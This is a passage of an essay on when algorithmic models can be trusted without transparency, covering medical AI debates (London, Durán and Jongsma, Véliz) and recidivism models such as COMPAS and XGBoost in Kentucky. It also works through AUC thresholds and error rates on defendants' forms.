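According to Shen, following a model's calculation has an advantage over running it in two situations. When data are scarce, a reader can imagine a case, work out what the model would do, and find a fault without any real examples. When the contract is vague, someone may see that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates, although Shen would rather people settled the definition before building the model.

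He also thinks that reading a model reveals failure better than it proves success. In one example, an image model recognises chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, which often appear in photographs of it. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will miss the sauce in photographs without a spoon. If the model relied on the sauce itself, people would still need to test its accuracy.

Recidivism prediction fits both situations. Outcomes are slow to arrive, and the contract is vague because courts want to know about crime, not just arrests or convictions. Shen's account therefore gives courts a reason to value transparency, even though his main claim is that trust doesn't require it. He also warns that people can trust a readable model more than they should, as the apartment-price experiments suggested.

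### The debate in medicine

Philosophers have debated accuracy and explanation mostly in the context of medicine, where Alex John London's case for accuracy is the best known. As Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) describe it in *“Just” Accuracy?*, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked. If careful tests show that an AI system is accurate, he sees no reason to demand an explanation that doctors often can't give for their own treatments. Demanding one could also lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

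Medical history gives this argument some support, since it shows that an explanation can make people confident in something that doesn't work. For decades, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

But evidence about a model may not generalize as well as evidence about a drug. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside the objection that a model that works at one hospital can fail at another in the same city. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin works in the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. These are good reasons to keep testing a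 model wherever it is used, but they justify transparency only to the extent that it catches problems the tests miss.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor may believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability:

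- developers have checked the algorithm against known solutions and real data;
- its results don't depend on arbitrary choices in how developers built it;
- similar systems have a good record of use;
- experts in the field endorse it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, and so on. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a short point table, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. They also suggest that building interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI, but this isn't true everywhere, since transparent and black-box models perform almost equally well on criminal records.

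Their paper also shows how easily people can misjudge a track record. In Broward County, COMPAS did only about as well as a point table with three yes-or-no questions, but a footnote in the paper calls COMPAS "highly accurate".

Durán and Jongsma claim less than London in one respect, because they separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm classifies a premature baby as being at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the prediction, and its reliability doesn't settle which group is right.

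Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If neither the doctor nor the patient can see those assumptions, the patient can't disagree with them. They also give an example of an algorithm becoming less reliable over time. Toxic waste from a factory causes severe cancers in one postcode, and the algorithm learns to associate that postcode with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may start to overestimate how severe cancers there are, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. They think only a randomised trial could reveal this. A readable model might reveal it sooner, since a local doctor who saw the postcode in the formula would know that the factory had closed.

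They also noticed that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves, first saying that trust doesn't require transparency and later calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient". In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe their theory as an alternative to transparency that doesn't require opening the algorithm. They also accept that the list of signs could grow to include, for example, a measure of how uncertain the algorithm is.

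Rueda and colleagues object to London on different grounds. They agree that accuracy matters most when the aim is to get the best results from limited resources. But they argue that when a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it, the hospital also owes them a fair procedure, which includes being able to learn how the algorithm reached its decision. Telling the patient who loses that the system is right 90% of the time doesn't explain why the liver went to someone else.

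Parole and bail resemble the liver case more than diagnosis. A patient and a doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, but a prisoner and a parole board may want different things, and the prisoner lives under restrictions meant to protect other people. So even if London's argument is correct about medicine, it is weaker in court.

Some philosophers also dispute that trustworthiness follows from success at the task in medicine. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes. A black box's extra accuracy helps nobody if doctors ignore it, and hospitals can test whether they do.

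### Two recidivism models under two contracts

Two of Wang and colleagues' models for Kentucky show how much depends on the contract. For any new charge within two years, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.759, and a transparent model with 28 yes-or-no items had 0.748. Suppose the state wants to use one of them next year and cares only about accuracy. If the uncertainty about next year's AUC follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004, roughly the variation between parts of the test data, these are the chances that each model fulfils the contract:

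| AUC the contract requires | 28-item model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.74 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 99% |
| 0.76 | 0.1% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the two models are equally trustworthy. With a threshold of 0.75, XGBoost is much more trustworthy, although the difference in accuracy is still 11 pairs in every 1,000. Someone who wanted XGBoost to win could choose the threshold that produces that result, so the state would have to explain why 0.75 is acceptable and 0.74 is not.

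The chances in the table also depend on next year's defendants being much like past ones. If uncertainty about this raises the standard deviation to 0.03, the chances of reaching 0.75 become 47% for the 28-item model and 62% for XGBoost. XGBoost is still the better choice on accuracy alone, but no longer clearly so.

Now suppose the contract also requires that at least 90% of defendants' forms contain no mistakes. If each entry has a 1% chance of error, about 33% of forms with 40 inputs and 25% of forms with 28 would contain a mistake, so both models would fail. If software copied the entries from court records and cut the error rate to 0.1%, the figures would fall to about 4% and 3%, and both would pass. Meeting this requirement depends much more on record-keeping than on the kind of model.

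Finally, suppose the contract gives defendants a right to check their scores. How much access they need depends on what "check" means. Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS form, needed to know whether correcting it would change his score. He could have found out by running the model again with the right answer, without seeing the formula. The state could offer this for XGBoost as easily as for the 28-item model, so Shen's level 2 access would be enough for this kind of check.

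A defendant may also want to check the calculation without relying on the state's software, or to argue that the model gives too much weight to an old arrest. With the 28-item model, the defendant can add up the score by hand in a few minutes and see the weight they want to dispute. With XGBoost, the defendant could change each of the 40 inputs in turn and see how the score changed. But the effect of one input can depend on the others, and the defendant would have to trust the state that this was the model it had used. If the contract includes this stronger right to check and dispute the score, XGBoost almost certainly can't fulfill it, however accurate it is.

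There is a good case for the stronger right, because the state imposes the score on someone whose interests conflict with its own. In Kentucky, granting that right would mean about 11 more wrongly ordered pairs in every 1,000.

### A scan with a large accuracy gap

The same right could do far more harm in image analysis. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a lung disease. A black box finds 90 of them and a transparent model finds 60, with the same number of false alarms. A contract that required a transparent calculation would leave 30 more sick people undiagnosed. Most patients would probably not accept that, and Shen is right that the black box is more trustworthy if the contract is to find the disease.

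Patients also have less need to check the calculation, because a doctor can often check the answer by looking at the same scan or ordering another test. No similar check exists for a forecast that a defendant will commit a crime in the next two years, so the defendant can challenge only the inputs and the calculation.

The hospital still has to confirm that the black box finds 90 of every 100 cases among its own patients. If the model had learned to recognise another hospital's equipment, it might find only 50, and the transparent model would be the better choice. The hospital could check this by testing the black box on local scans with known diagnoses before anyone relied on it.

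Such a hospital can keep its black box and still find explanations useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with an AI system's help. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the system. The paper cites other studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, so a hospital would also have to test the heat maps on its own staff.
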